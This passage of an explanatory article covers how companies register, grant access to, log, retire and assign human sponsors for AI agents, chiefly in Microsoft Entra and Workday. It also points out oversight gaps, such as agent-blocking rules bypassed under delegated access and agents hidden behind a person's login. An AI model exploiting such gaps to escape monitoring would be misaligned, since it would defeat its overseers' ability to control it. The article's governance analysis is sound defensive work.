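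For systems that accept only user accounts, an administrator can give the agent one, which Entra ties permanently to a single agent identity. Like the agent identity, the account has no password, and Microsoft bars it from privileged administrator roles. Microsoft recommends the account for long-term "digital employees" that need mailboxes, chat access and "inclusion in HR systems". One of its examples is an AI sales representative that appears in the company address list and has a human manager on the org chart.

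The invoice agent needs an account because suppliers send their invoices by email, and Microsoft's mail system is among the systems that require a user account. The company can create the account without adding the agent to the org chart.

#### Acting for a person or acting alone

The administrator also has to choose between two kinds of access, which Microsoft calls delegated and autonomous. With delegated access, the agent acts for a person and uses rights the person already has. The token lists the person as its subject and the agent as the actor. With autonomous access, the agent uses rights the company has granted to the agent itself.

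Delegated access suits an assistant that answers the clerk's questions about a late invoice, since it should show her only what she is already allowed to see. Autonomous access is better for the invoice agent because it processes the mailbox even when no one is at work, and the company can let it prepare payments without giving it the clerk's right to release them.

The choice also affects which security rules apply. Companies use Conditional Access to set rules that Entra checks before it issues a token, such as a rule that blocks risky agents. Entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists two recent clarifications. Rules aimed at agent identities don't apply when an agent acts for a person, because the person is the subject of the token, so an agent blocked by such a rule could still get in this way. Rules aimed at "all users"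 also don't apply to agents' user accounts.

#### Access that runs out

Last, the administrator decides what the account may access. The quickest way is to grant each permission directly, but Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that direct grants lack expiry dates, approval and audit controls. The administrator can instead bundle permissions into an access package, with up to three stages of approval and an end date. The agent can then request the package in code, its sponsor can request it, or an administrator can assign it.

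As the end date approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can ask for an extension. If the sponsor does nothing, the access ends. This is a good default for software that people easily forget about, but if a head of accounts payable ignored the email, several hundred invoices would go unprocessed.

According to Microsoft, access packages for agents can contain group memberships, directory roles and permissions to use an application's programming interface, but not SAP roles. Finance departments will run into this limit early, because SAP makes some of the most widely used accounting software. A company that runs it could put an agent's access to the invoice mailbox in a package with an end date. It would need another way to grant the SAP role that lets the agent prepare payments, even though that role needs an end date most.

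### What the logs still mix together

Separate accounts should produce a log that shows who acted. They mostly do, with more effort than the word "identity" suggests.

Microsoft's audit log records changes to the directory, such as a new account. Its sign-in log records each time an account obtains a token. Its Graph activity log records requests made through Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to read mail and other company data.

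Microsoft acknowledges in its FAQ that the audit log doesn't distinguish agents from other accounts by default. The log records an agent identity's actions as those of a service principal, and the actions of an agent's user account as those of a user. The Graph activity log has the same weakness. To find out whether a "user" was an agent, an investigator has to look up the account's type by its identifier or match the entry against the sign-in log.

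Elsewhere, Microsoft describes a more useful audit log, in which every event has a field that marks the account as an agent or as "notAgentic". The two descriptions are just about compatible, because Entra files agents' actions under the old headings and the field distinguishes them, though the FAQ may also be out of date. A program that retrieves the log must include a special instruction in its request to receive the value that marks an agent's user account, so an analyst who omits the instruction will miss the agents that look most like people.

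The sign-in log is the easiest to use. It has a filter labelled "Is Agent", with the options yes and no.

### What Workday's register records

Workday approached the problem from the HR side with its Agent System of Record, announced in *The Next Generation of Workforce Management is Here* (February 2025). The system would let companies define agents' roles and responsibilities, control their access, forecast their costs and monitor them in real time. Lattice had abandoned a similar idea seven months earlier, but Workday faced no major customer backlash. This may be partly because Workday talked mainly about managing software, though its executives also described employees, contingent workers and agents as parts of one workforce.

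Workday's product is now generally available. The company describes the product's agents as "governed like employees" and says customers can see which agents are running, who owns them and what they cost. The administrator's guide from Workday (2026), dated 24 July, explains more exactly what a customer gets.

In Workday, each agent has a definition that lists its name, a short description, its skills, and the tools each skill uses. The definition does not include an owner, a manager or a cost. A skill is a task such as changing a job title. Each skill runs in one of two modes, which closely match Microsoft's two kinds of access. In delegate mode the agent acts for a worker, and in ambient mode it acts as itself. Workday creates a separate account for each mode, so an agent can have two.

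Of the four things Workday promised to manage, it does the most to manage access. When a worker uses an agent in delegate mode, Workday first checks whether she may use the agent's skill and then whether she may do the underlying task herself. If only recruiters have access to the skill for opening a job vacancy, another employee can't use it, even if she could open the vacancy by hand. An ambient agent has only the permissions an administrator has given its own security group. Workday runs these checks each time the agent acts, so they limit what it can actually do.

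An administrator can switch each of an agent's skills on or off, so skills do more than describe the agent. The rest of an agent's role is only a name and a line of text, so an "invoice agent" can still do other things that its permissions allow.

Workday customers pay for agent use partly through credits, and a separate console covers consumption. But several of the reports that would show whether an agent is worth its cost, including those on sessions, numbers of users and use of each skill, cover only agents that Workday built. A company that built its own invoice agent would see it in the register but not how much it was used.

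#### Beyond Workday's own systems

All these controls apply where an agent accesses Workday. The invoice agent also reads a mailbox and might look up a supplier on a bank's website, where Workday's security groups have no effect.

Workday claims that customers can register and monitor agents through its Agent Gateway even when those agents use no Workday data. Monitoring an agent doesn't restrict what it does, though, and the gateway can presumably monitor only what passes through it. Agent Passport, which Workday (2026) announced in June, might go further. It is meant to allow, block or redirect an agent's actions as they happen, and to stop every affected agent with one revocation. It will also test agents against public standards, including the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Those tests cover areas such as resistance to attack, but an agent could pass them all while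 using a human clerk's login.

Workday announced Agent Passport before it was ready, and Techzine's *Workday Build adds Developer Agent and AI security tools* gives the end of 2026 as the date for general availability. It also describes tools that let agents inherit Workday's permissions and audit trail, and separate connectors for actions outside Workday. For now, a company should assume that Workday's register can describe an agent's work anywhere but can restrict it only inside Workday.

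In October, Workday (2026) introduced agents that run payroll and accounting checks in the background. Customers can set which actions these agents take alone and which need a person's approval. This is a welcome feature, since Franklin's Lattice announcement left out agents' authority to act, but it applies only to Workday's own agents doing tasks within Workday.

### Two registers that both want to be the only one

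Among these products, the nearest rival to Workday's is Microsoft's Agent 365. Microsoft is merging its lists of agents into Agent 365, which it describes as one place to discover and manage all agents, and Entra supplies the agents' identities. Workday calls its own register the "single source of truth" for all of a company's agents, so a customer that buys both products will have two registers that are each marketed as covering every agent.

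Computer Weekly's *Workday Rising Day 3* reported a collaboration under which customers can use Workday to register agents built with Microsoft's tools, with each registration linked to the agent's Entra identity. This link helps, but vendors still compete to manage agents. Josh Bersin's *Workday Makes A Play To Manage Your AI Agents*, an HR industry analyst's account of the 2025 launch, points out that customers who manage other firms' agents through Workday have less reason to replace Workday. Bersin likes the product but thinks agents are more like "highly programmable robots" than digital workers.

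The buyer uses an agent's directory and HR records for different purposes, as the invoice agent's entries show. Suppose the company uses Microsoft for its directory and email, and Workday for HR and accounting.

| | Directory entry in Entra | Record in Workday |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Invoice agent | Invoice agent |
| Identifiers | One for the agent identity, another for its user account | One for the record, and an account for ambient mode |
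| Origin | Blueprint: "Invoice processing" | Built by the company, with the platform it runs on |
| Tasks | Only what the blueprint's name implies | Match invoice to order; check bank details; prepare payment |
| Access | Invoice mailbox, until 31 March | May prepare payments, may not release them |
| Responsible person | Sponsor: head of accounts payable | Written into the description |
| AI model | Kept elsewhere | Written into the description |

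The directory entry can be used to grant or revoke an agent's access to every system that accepts Entra's tokens, but it contains little about what the agent is for. The Workday record describes the agent's job better but controls access only to Workday.

IT should manage the directory entry, because creating blueprints and access packages is administrators' work. Security should write the sign-in rules, monitor the logs and have the power to disable an agent immediately without asking the department that uses it. HR therefore has a smaller role than one might expect from the phrase "digital workforce". Even in Workday, registering an agent requires permissions over security settings that few HR managers have or want.

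Other teams need early notice from HR when a person responsible for an agent is about to leave. HR can also use the register to see how work is shifting between people and software. An organization that already uses Workday for finance has a good reason to register its agents there. The benefit is much smaller if the organization uses Workday only for holidays and payroll, which an invoice agent would never touch.

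### One payment, four log entries

On an ordinary morning, the agent handles an invoice from an office furniture supplier. The entries below assume that it reads mail through Microsoft Graph and works in Workday's ambient mode.

| Time | Event | Log | Name on the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:55 | The agent obtains a token for the mailbox | Entra sign-in log | The agent's user account, marked as an agent |
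| 09:02 | The agent reads the supplier's email | Graph activity log | A user, identified only by number |
| 09:03 | The agent matches the order and prepares the payment | Workday audit trail | The agent's Workday account |
| 11:40 | The clerk releases the payment | Workday audit trail | The clerk |

Because the agent has its own account, an auditor can tell from the last two lines that the agent prepared the payment and the clerk released it. If the agent had used the clerk's login, all four lines would show the clerk's name.

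Tracing the error to its source takes longer. The 09:02 entry looks like a person's until the auditor matches its number with the sign-in log. The agent also appears under three identifiers, two in Entra and one in Workday, so someone should have recorded all three in the register before anything went wrong. The sign-in log has no separate line for this invoice. The agent handles 400 invoices in an eight-hour day, or 50 an hour, so if a token lasts an hour, one sign-in covers 50 invoices.

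The logs also don't record why the agent accepted the bank details. Workday reports agents' inputs and outputs, but only for agents it built and only for the past 30 days. A supplier with 30-day payment terms may not have noticed a missing payment by then. The company therefore needs the agent to have its own log of the invoice number, the documents it consulted and the result of each check, kept for at least as long as the invoices.

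In delegate mode, Workday would instead record the 09:03 entry as performed by the agent on behalf of the clerk, and the 11:40 entry as performed by the clerk. The log would still be accurate, but the same person would be responsible for both preparing and releasing the payment. Finance departments normally separate those two steps so that no one can pay out money alone. Ambient mode is therefore the better choice for a payments agent, even if delegate mode is easier to configure.

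### How well the staff life cycle fits

Companies change what people can access when they join, change roles or leave, and vendors have applied the same process to agents. It works better for adding and retiring an agent than for changing its role.

Like a new clerk, a new agent needs a stated purpose, the smallest workable set of permissions and someone's approval. Workday sensibly creates the agent's account in a disabled state and enables it only when an administrator activates the agent.

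#### When an agent "moves"

When a person changes department, the directory can adjust her access automatically through dynamic groups, which admit everyone who fits a rule, such as "works in finance". Microsoft says in its FAQ that these rules can't target agents' user accounts, but its page on those accounts lists dynamic groups among their capabilities. Until Microsoft resolves the contradiction, administrators should manually add agents to groups and remove them.

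An agent rarely changes department. Its instructions, tools or underlying AI model change more often. A new model can immediately alter how the agent reads every invoice, even though its identifier, sponsor and permissions stay the same. Microsoft's list of the basic components of an Entra agent identity does not include the model.

A company could use Workday's register to make an administrator configure and activate an agent from outside Workday again whenever its model changes. Workday doesn't present the register this way. When the company submits an agent's definition, Workday updates the existing entry if the name, version and provider all match, and otherwise creates a new registration. The company would therefore need to change the version each time it changed the model. The agent's history would then be spread over several entries, and somebody would have to deactivate the old ones.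 These drawbacks seem acceptable for software that prepares payments, but probably not for an agent that books meeting rooms.

#### When an agent leaves

The comparison with staff is most useful when it comes to removing agents promptly. An agent that is no longer needed still has its permissions and, unlike a former employee, may keep using them.

According to Entradiff, Microsoft is previewing an Entra policy that notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. An administrator has to turn the policy on and choose which agents it covers. It could disable agents that are still needed. An agent that runs only on the last day of each quarter would be idle for 92 days between 30 June and 30 September, so Entra would disable it two days before it was due. Its sponsor couldn't reverse this alone, because sponsors can disable agents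 but can't re-enable them. The policy would also miss an agent that runs every night to produce a report nobody reads, because that agent is never inactive for long enough.

Microsoft warns that when a company deletes an agent identity, the associated user account stays in the directory. The account can no longer sign in, but the directory doesn't show it as disabled or deleted, and an administrator has to remove it manually. This is mostly a nuisance, although it will confuse anyone trying to count agents. It is more dangerous to disable the user account while the identity remains active. The mailbox is gone and the agent appears to have been removed, but it can still obtain tokens and act in other systems. Rencore, which sells software for governing Microsoft systems, checks for agents in this state.

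The hypothetical company has a third account to close. Workday issues its own credentials to the invoice agent, so disabling the agent in Entra might not stop it from preparing payments. Deactivating the agent in Workday is a separate step that hides it from users but keeps its record in case someone wants to reactivate it. The retirement checklist should cover both systems and end with a test that the agent can no longer access either one.

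#### Copies, and agents that last for minutes

A staff record is designed for one worker, but at the end of the month the company might run five copies of the invoice agent at once to clear a backlog. Microsoft advises customers to let such copies share one identity, arguing that separate identities would add work without improving audit, access or accountability. This is right as long as the copies are identical. If one copy is still using last month's supplier list and prepares bad payments, the directory's logs can't show which copy prepared them, so the agent's own log needs to include a number for each copy.

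Microsoft recommends separate identities for copies of an agent that need different access, such as when each department has its own instance of an audit agent. BNY similarly ties each copy of a digital employee to one team. Separate identities are useful if the company might ever want to give two copies different permissions or switch off one without the other.

Very short-lived agents are even harder to register. One agent may create another to do a single task and remove it minutes later. Microsoft presents agent identities as designed for this, and its introduction to them describes agents that a workflow creates and destroys thousands of times a day. But its design guide, while allowing temporary identities for particular interactions, advises against creating one for every document or meeting at high volume, which "isn't practical with directory-level identities today". Some platforms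 from other vendors are also limited to 250 agent identities per blueprint.

A company can approve the blueprint for short-lived agents, including the limits on what any agent made from it may do. It isn't practical to write a job description for each agent that exists for four minutes, or to ask a manager to approve it. The nearest equivalent in employment is a contract with a temp agency, where the client agrees on the type of worker and the tasks without interviewing each person.

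### Agents that nobody registered

Registers contain only the agents that a person or platform has entered. Workday's Find Unregistered Workday Agents report lists only Workday's own agents that the customer is eligible to register, so it would not find an agent that the finance team had built itself. To register an agent from elsewhere, a developer has to submit its definition to Workday.

Microsoft can register more agents automatically because people build many of them with its tools. An agent built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents with little code, can receive an identity when it is created, with its creator as sponsor. In September 2026, Microsoft also began automatically moving older Copilot Studio agents onto Agent ID, according to Entradiff. But Microsoft says agents in Foundry, its platform for developers, share one identity per project until someone publishes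 them, so during testing, when agents are perhaps most likely to misbehave, the log records only which project was responsible.

Some companies will also end up with a register full of agents that nobody approved. One Entra setting lets any user create a blueprint. This makes registration easy, so people have less reason to avoid it, but a long list of experiments is hard to review. Turning the setting off keeps the list short but may lead people to experiment where it is harder to see. A reasonable compromise is to let anyone register an agent but require approval before it can reach payments, personal data or customers.

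The hardest agents to find are those that still use a person's login, which is not always due to carelessness. An agent identity can't sign in through Entra's ordinary sign-in pages, so it has to use an application's programming interface. If an old accounting system has only a web page for people, the finance team may conclude that the agent can work only through the clerk's login. Entra would then mark everything the agent did as "notAgentic", because the label describes the type of account, not its user, and a search for agents would miss it. Security staff would have to look for behaviour that no clerk could manage, such as an account that opens 50 invoices an hour through the night.

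## Naming the people who answer for an agent

Once an agent has its own account, the company has to decide whose names go beside it. Microsoft's Entra directory has three roles for this. An owner is the agent's technical administrator, usually a developer or someone in IT. A sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. A manager is the person it reports to in the organization's hierarchy. Microsoft gives them very different powers:

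| | Owner | Sponsor | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Entra require one? | No | Yes | No |
| Who can hold the role | A person or a software account | A person or certain kinds of group | A person |
| Change settings and credentials | Yes | No | No |
| Disable the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Re-enable it | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Delete it, with a chance to restore it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delete it permanently | Yes | No | No |

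Microsoft contradicts itself on who can re-enable an agent. It reserves this power for owners in one passage but lists "enabling and disabling" among a sponsor's permitted actions in another. A company should test whether a sponsor can re-enable a harmless agent before relying on either version.

The manager is the only one colleagues would recognize as the agent's boss, but she has the least power over it. She can see it in a list of agents that report to her and request access packages that let its user account into more systems, but she can't switch it off. If the invoice agent starts preparing payments to the wrong accounts, she has to find an owner, a sponsor or an administrator to stop it.

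Microsoft designed it this way to separate technical administration from business accountability and to give nobody more permissions than they need. That is reasonable, since few companies would want every line manager to be able to delete software. One person can also hold two roles. The hypothetical company can make its head of accounts payable the invoice agent's sponsor, whether or not she is also the agent's manager. The risk is that someone sees her name above the agent on the org chart and assumes she can stop it.

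The title of sponsor can mislead people too. An agent's identity and its user account can each have sponsors, but only the identity's sponsor can disable the agent. The user account's sponsor can request access for the account but can't change anything, because Microsoft borrowed that role from the one it uses for outside guests. The invoice agent has both an identity and a user account, so if an administrator names the head of accounts payable as sponsor of only the user account, she will have no more power than a manager. Entradiff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) records that Microsoft reworded its advice in July. Microsoft advises customers to treat the identity's sponsor as the main responsible party and, if the user account also needs a sponsor, to enter the same person or group on both.

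Owners are optional, so an agent can have someone who may stop it and nobody, short of a directory administrator, who may repair it.

### Responsibility on paper

Entra requires a sponsor to create an agent identity, but it can assign one without anyone choosing. When a person creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Entra makes that person the sponsor. A temp in the finance department who builds an agent to sort invoices could become accountable for its purpose and future without knowing the role exists.

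It makes some sense for the creator to be the default sponsor, because the creator knows the agent best at the start. Microsoft notes that creators often sponsor agents that haven't been published yet. Once an agent is in real use, its sponsor typically comes from the team that uses it, so someone has to remember to make the change. Microsoft exempts its agent administrators from the default to avoid overburdening them with responsibility for individual agents. Other employees who build many agents can be overburdened too, but they have no such exemption.

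Assigning groups as sponsors can dilute the role further. Microsoft's security guidance describes the sponsor as "a human user who is accountable" for the agent's life cycle and access, but Entra also accepts groups and gives every member a sponsor's rights. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups. Some of these can be dynamic groups, whose membership updates automatically, so a new accountant could become a sponsor of the invoice agent just by joining the finance department. Her rights may not take effect for up to 24 hours, according to Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*.

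Giving a group the power to disable an agent is mostly helpful, because somebody can do it while a colleague is on holiday. But it doesn't help to make the whole group answer for the agent, because when Entra notifies forty sponsors that the agent's access is about to expire, each can assume that another will deal with it.

Sponsors also change jobs and leave. Microsoft advertises that an agent's ownership can be switched when its sponsor is gone. A sponsor can name her successor before she goes, but afterwards an owner or an administrator has to do it, and the administrator may not know who in finance understands the agent. Replacing the name is also easier than preparing the new sponsor, who needs to learn what the agent is for, which invoices it tends to get wrong and how to turn it off. Most of that information isn't in the directory.

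### What staff say about who is responsible

Surveys suggest that unclear responsibility is common, although companies with something to sell paid for most of them.

The most familiar figure comes from Asana, a maker of work management software, which surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers in the United States and the United Kingdom in August 2025, according to HR Dive. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports that a third had no idea whom to contact when an AI problem arose. Other accounts say the question was who is responsible when an agent fails. The AI Economy's *Workers Hesitant to Trust AI Agents with Their Work* gives the answers as the end user (22%), the IT team (20%) and the agent's creator (9%), while 33% thought that no human was responsible or weren't sure whom to blame. ITPro's version probably misdescribes the finding, because a worker can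 know whom to contact about a problem without knowing who is to blame for it.

The 33% also combines people who said that nobody is responsible with people who said they didn't know. The first answer is an opinion about the company, but people who don't know may work for a company with an excellent register that they have never needed to open. Computing's *UK workers say AI agents are 'unreliable'* reported a combined share of 39% among British workers. In support, ITPro cites a Wharton report that found that a third of enterprises have no individual role accountable for AI. But that finding concerns posts such as chief AI officer, and a company could have one and still not know who answers for its invoice agent.

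Specialists are less often unsure, but they disagree. In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asked 228 IT and security professionals who is responsible when an agent takes an unintended or undesired action. *Who owns AI agent access?* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 28% named security or IT, 25% development or engineering, and 18% business or product owners, while 15% were unsure. Microsoft intends its sponsor to be a business owner, so fewer than one in five respondents placed responsibility where Microsoft's design would.

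Naming an owner for an AI agent may do little to make accountability clear. Ivanti's *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026), the newest large survey, is based partly on responses collected in February and March from 1,500 IT professionals in six countries, all at organizations with at least 500 staff. While 85% said that every AI agent and workflow in their IT organization has a named, accountable owner, only 42% said that accountability is clear. If the same people answered both questions, at least 43% reported an owner for every agent but did not say that accountability is clear. Ivanti sells IT management software and recommends more of it as the remedy. The 85% also looks high, since IT staff can't know whether agents they haven't found have owners.

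*The Enterprise Accountability Gap*, published by the audit firm Schellman in August 2026, describes a similar pattern. Most enterprises can name an owner for AI decisions, but few know what happens when a risk turns into an incident.

These surveys measure what people believe about responsibility. A company could check its own case more directly by picking ten agents from the register, phoning the person named beside each one, and asking what the agent does and how to stop it.

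### When the nearest person takes the blame

Naming someone to answer for an agent can also harm that person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator had little control over. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

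One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator for one crucial water level, so the operators inferred it from another reading, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Plant managers had ignored recurring problems with the filter that started the trouble, but newspapers still reported human error as the main cause.

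Elish tells a similar story about Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control within minutes. Two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft more than flying them. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus had begun replacing that type of sensor and had not yet done so on this plane.

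The operators and pilots made serious mistakes, and Elish doesn't deny it. She objects that the explanation left out the designers and managers who had made those mistakes likely.

She also offers a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. People blamed its manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the public heard about the accidents, months of investigation had established that a software error had made it do something its designers never intended. A crumple zone is therefore more likely where the system works roughly as its designers intended, the operator could in principle have noticed the problem, and people assign blame quickly.

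The invoice clerk fits this description better than the agent's manager does. The company accepted an agent that gets 2% of its drafts wrong, so bad drafts are part of normal operation. The clerk had the bank details on her screen when she released the payment, and her name is on the last line of the log. She handles 400 drafts in an eight-hour day, which gives her an average of at most 72 seconds for each. She could have caught any one of the day's eight bad drafts, but no one could reasonably expect her to catch them all.

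Whether an agent manager is in the same position depends on what she decided. Suppose the head of accounts payable asked for the agent and chose to have one clerk check all its work. She controlled two of the causes of the loss, so holding her responsible is ordinary accountability. A team leader who inherited the agent in a reorganization and can't disable it is much closer to Elish's operators. But even she has some informal power. Unlike the Air France pilots, who couldn't pause the flight, she can tell the clerk to release nothing until IT has looked at the problem.

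Asana's respondents were more than twice as likely to hold the end user responsible as the agent's creator, as Elish would predict. But in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, some managers shifted blame towards the software, whereas in Elish's cases the technology isn't blamed. Both could happen in the same company. Colleagues might blame the agent while HR, which can't discipline software, opens a disciplinary file on the clerk. Neither the survey nor the experiment measures what employers do to staff after an agent makes a mistake. Elish's main cases are also public disasters in which journalists shaped opinion, whereas a misdirected payment seldom makes the news. The crumple zone is therefore a plausible warning about agents, but nobody has tested it in offices.

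### The case for a single name

None of this is a good reason to leave the name off. Elish thinks it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because society can't hold machines accountable in a way that serves justice. She also discusses the opposite failure, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called "the problem of many hands". So many programmers and executives were involved in the Therac-25 that it was hard to tell which of them were responsible.

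Shared responsibility also causes practical problems. The Cloud Security Alliance's own report on its January survey, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), warns that unclear ownership can delay decisions when an agent exceeds its scope or exposes sensitive data. In 9% of the organizations, nobody was clearly responsible for how agents log in and what they can access. Deloitte notes that several technology executives now share leadership of AI and recommends named owners and clear decision rights.

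A better argument, which these sources don't make, is that a person who knows she will have to explain the losses has a reason to ask beforehand for the power to prevent them. The head of accounts payable might refuse to sponsor the invoice agent until IT shows her how to stop it and the finance director gives her a second clerk. Forty sponsors in a dynamic group would never negotiate like this. The argument works only if she is free to refuse. If her boss enters her name without asking, the company has created the crumple zone it should have avoided.

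Organizations often make one person answer for work that other people did. A finance director answers for accounts she didn't prepare, and most people think this is fair because she chose the staff, set the procedures and could have delayed publication. A sponsor can fairly answer for an agent that a vendor built, IT configured and a clerk checked, but she needs comparable control over how it operates.

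### What makes an assignment real

The person who answers for an agent should meet four conditions:

- She knows what the agent does, including what it does with unusual cases.
- She can stop it.
- She has time to check its work.
- She bears some consequence if it does harm, and she knew this when she accepted the role.

At the hypothetical company, nobody meets all four conditions by default. The clerk bears consequences because she is the easiest person to discipline. But she sees only the agent's drafts and has 72 seconds per invoice, and although she can reject a payment, she can't stop the agent. The developer who owns the agent knows how it works and can disable it, but seldom looks at an invoice and loses little when a supplier goes unpaid. The head of accounts payable has to answer to the finance director and, as sponsor, can disable the agent in Entra. But she may never have watched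 it handle a credit note, and running a department leaves her little time to oversee it.

She is still the best candidate, because the company can supply what she lacks. Microsoft expects sponsors to judge whether an agent's behaviour is normal during a security incident. She can do that only if she has seen how the agent normally behaves, so before accepting the role she might work through twenty awkward invoices and compare her results with the agent's. The developer should also tell her whenever the agent's instructions or AI model change.

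Many organizations are unsure they could stop an agent in time. Baron reports that 29% of respondents were very confident they could rapidly revoke an agent's access if it behaved unexpectedly or maliciously, and another 35% were moderately confident. The head of accounts payable needs the right to deactivate the invoice agent in both Workday and Entra, or the phone number of someone who can. Rehearsing the shutdown at a quiet time would show how long it takes.

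Time is harder to give her, since the company has to take it from her other work. Her job description should at least set aside hours for the agent. The consequences she faces should match what she controls. Charging bad payments to her department's budget would give her a reason to care about the error rate, whereas threatening to dismiss her over a single bad payment would encourage her to hide it.

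The company could then divide the work like this:

| Task | Person | What that person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Builds and repairs the agent | Developer in IT, as owner | Written payment rules from finance |
| Approves its purpose, its access and any major change | Head of accounts payable, as sponsor | Notice of each change and the right to refuse it |
| Reviews each payment | Clerk | The invoice, order and bank details side by side, and permission to fall behind |
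| Stops it | Head of accounts payable, or a deputy when she is away; IT security at night | Tested rights in both Entra and Workday |
| Explains a loss to the finance director | Head of accounts payable | The agent's own log and the developer's help in reading it |

The clerk appears only once, as a reviewer. She should answer for careless reviewing, such as releasing a payment she never opened, but she shouldn't have to explain why the agent made the mistake or why she had so many drafts to check. She also needs permission to fall behind, because a clerk who has to clear 400 drafts by five o'clock can't spend ten minutes on a suspicious one.

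### Agents that create or instruct other agents

Agents can also create other agents, with no person present to become the sponsor by default. Suppose the invoice agent creates a helper for each batch of scanned documents. When software creates an agent identity by itself, Microsoft requires it to name at least one person or supported group as sponsor. A developer can meet this requirement by writing one person's name into the code, but that person then sponsors every helper the agent creates and can't know what each one does. Software can also be an owner, which is useful for deleting old helpers automatically, but then the sponsor may be the only person on the record.

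The company should assign responsibility for the helpers at the level of the blueprint it makes them from. The blueprint's sponsor can approve what any helper may do and answer for all of them as a class. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* explains that the blueprint's page also lists every agent identity made from it. The head of accounts payable should sponsor the blueprint for the invoice agent's helpers, since they already answer for the agent that creates them.

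Instructions between existing agents are more difficult, because each agent may have a different sponsor. Suppose the purchasing department's agent misreads an email and changes an order from 10 desks to 100. The supplier delivers 100 desks and bills for them. The invoice agent finds that the invoice matches the order and prepares the payment. The clerk sees that the two documents agree and releases it, so everyone in accounts payable has done their job properly.

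The purchasing agent's sponsor should answer for the changed order. The head of accounts payable should answer for the narrower decision to let her agent rely on orders that another agent can change without a person's approval. She could have required someone in purchasing to confirm any increase above a certain value. Sponsors need to settle who answers for what when they connect two agents, because after a loss each will have a good argument that the other was responsible.

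Few organizations could reliably reconstruct such a chain. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 28% could trace an agent's actions back to a human sponsor in all their environments, according to *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026), published by the identity software vendor Strata. Without a record of which agent made a change and what prompted it, the first human name an investigator finds will be the clerk's. The purchasing agent should therefore attach its own identifier to every change, along with the name of the person or the email that prompted it, and the invoice agent should copy both into its log.

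## Setting how many agents one person supervises

A person responsible for AI agents needs time to watch each one, so every added agent leaves less time for the others. Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) proposed a new metric for this problem, the human-agent ratio, which is the number of people relative to the number of agents they direct in a team or task.

Microsoft asks leaders to work out how many agents each role or task needs, and how many people it takes to guide them. It warns that too few agents per person leaves both people and agents underused, while too many means people can no longer apply judgment to what the agents do, which increases risk to the business and may burn out staff. Microsoft gives no target ratio because it expects the right one to vary by task.

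That is a fair reason, but a finance director learns from it only that she should have neither too many agents nor too few. Microsoft also cites a Harvard experiment here, in which individuals with AI outperformed teams without it, and teams with AI produced the most top-quality work. As Microsoft describes it, the experiment compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so it doesn't help her decide whether one person should run three agents or thirty.

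### What a survey of intentions can show

Microsoft calls a person who builds, delegates to and manages agents an "agent boss". It predicts that every employee will become one, and it uses seven indicators to find people who already think like one. These include using AI several times a week, trusting it with important tasks and saving an hour a day with it. Only one indicator concerns managing agents, and it measures whether people could see this becoming part of their own or their team's job within five years (36% of leaders and 21% of employees could). None of the seven measures whether a person notices an agent's mistakes, although that ability limits how many agents one person can safely supervise.

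Microsoft reports that 28% of managers are considering hiring "AI workforce managers" to lead teams of people and agents. The figure comes from an online survey of 31,000 knowledge workers in 31 countries, which a research firm ran for Microsoft in February and March 2025. According to an endnote, respondents were asked what new roles their company was considering over the next 12 to 18 months. Microsoft counts anyone who manages a team as a manager, including people who make no business decisions, so many of the 28% were guessing at their employer's plans and couldn't have approved such a post themselves. Microsoft also writes that 32% "plan to hire" AI agent specialists, but that figure comes from the same question about what companies were considering.

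A survey like this can show that an idea has reached managers and, if researchers repeat it with the same wording, whether the idea is spreading. It can't show whether anyone created the roles or whether they helped. Microsoft also sells agents, and it published a good deal about which AI roles companies might add but nothing about how many agents their staff could keep up with.

By May 2026 the shorter of the two periods in the question had passed, so Microsoft could have reported how many companies had hired an AI workforce manager, but its *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) does not return to the subject. The report uses neither "human-agent ratio" nor "agent boss", although Microsoft used "agent boss" in its BNY case study the same month. Microsoft's emphasis has moved to evaluation, with a warning that one bad output is manageable but that the risk compounds when bad outputs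 get through at scale. The first question it wants companies to answer is "Who reviews agent performance?"

Asking this is more useful than asking for a ratio, because the answer identifies a person whose available hours the company can find out. The new survey can't show whether managers' views have changed, however. It covers 20,000 people in 10 countries and excludes anyone who never uses AI. Microsoft's analysis of what makes AI valuable at work also relies entirely on respondents' self-reports, and Microsoft describes the results as associations, "not causal effects".

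### Why the number of agents is a poor unit

Headcount is a tolerable measure of a manager's load because one person can do only so much in a day, but agents have no comparable limit. Microsoft reports that the number of active agents in its Microsoft 365 software grew fifteenfold in a year. It counts an agent as active if someone used it on one day in the past 28 or if it completed a single run by itself. The invoice agent, which would handle about 8,000 invoices over the 20 working days in that period, would count the same as an agent that somebody tried once and forgot.

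The count becomes even less informative when agents are copied or split. When the hypothetical company runs five copies of its invoice agent at the end of the month, the directory still shows one agent, while the clerk receives up to five times as many drafts. If a developer split the agent into three, with one reading invoices, one matching orders and one checking bank details, the clerk would have three agents but the same amount of work. The nine digital employees that Rachel Lewis oversaw at BNY count as nine, however many agents each one contains.

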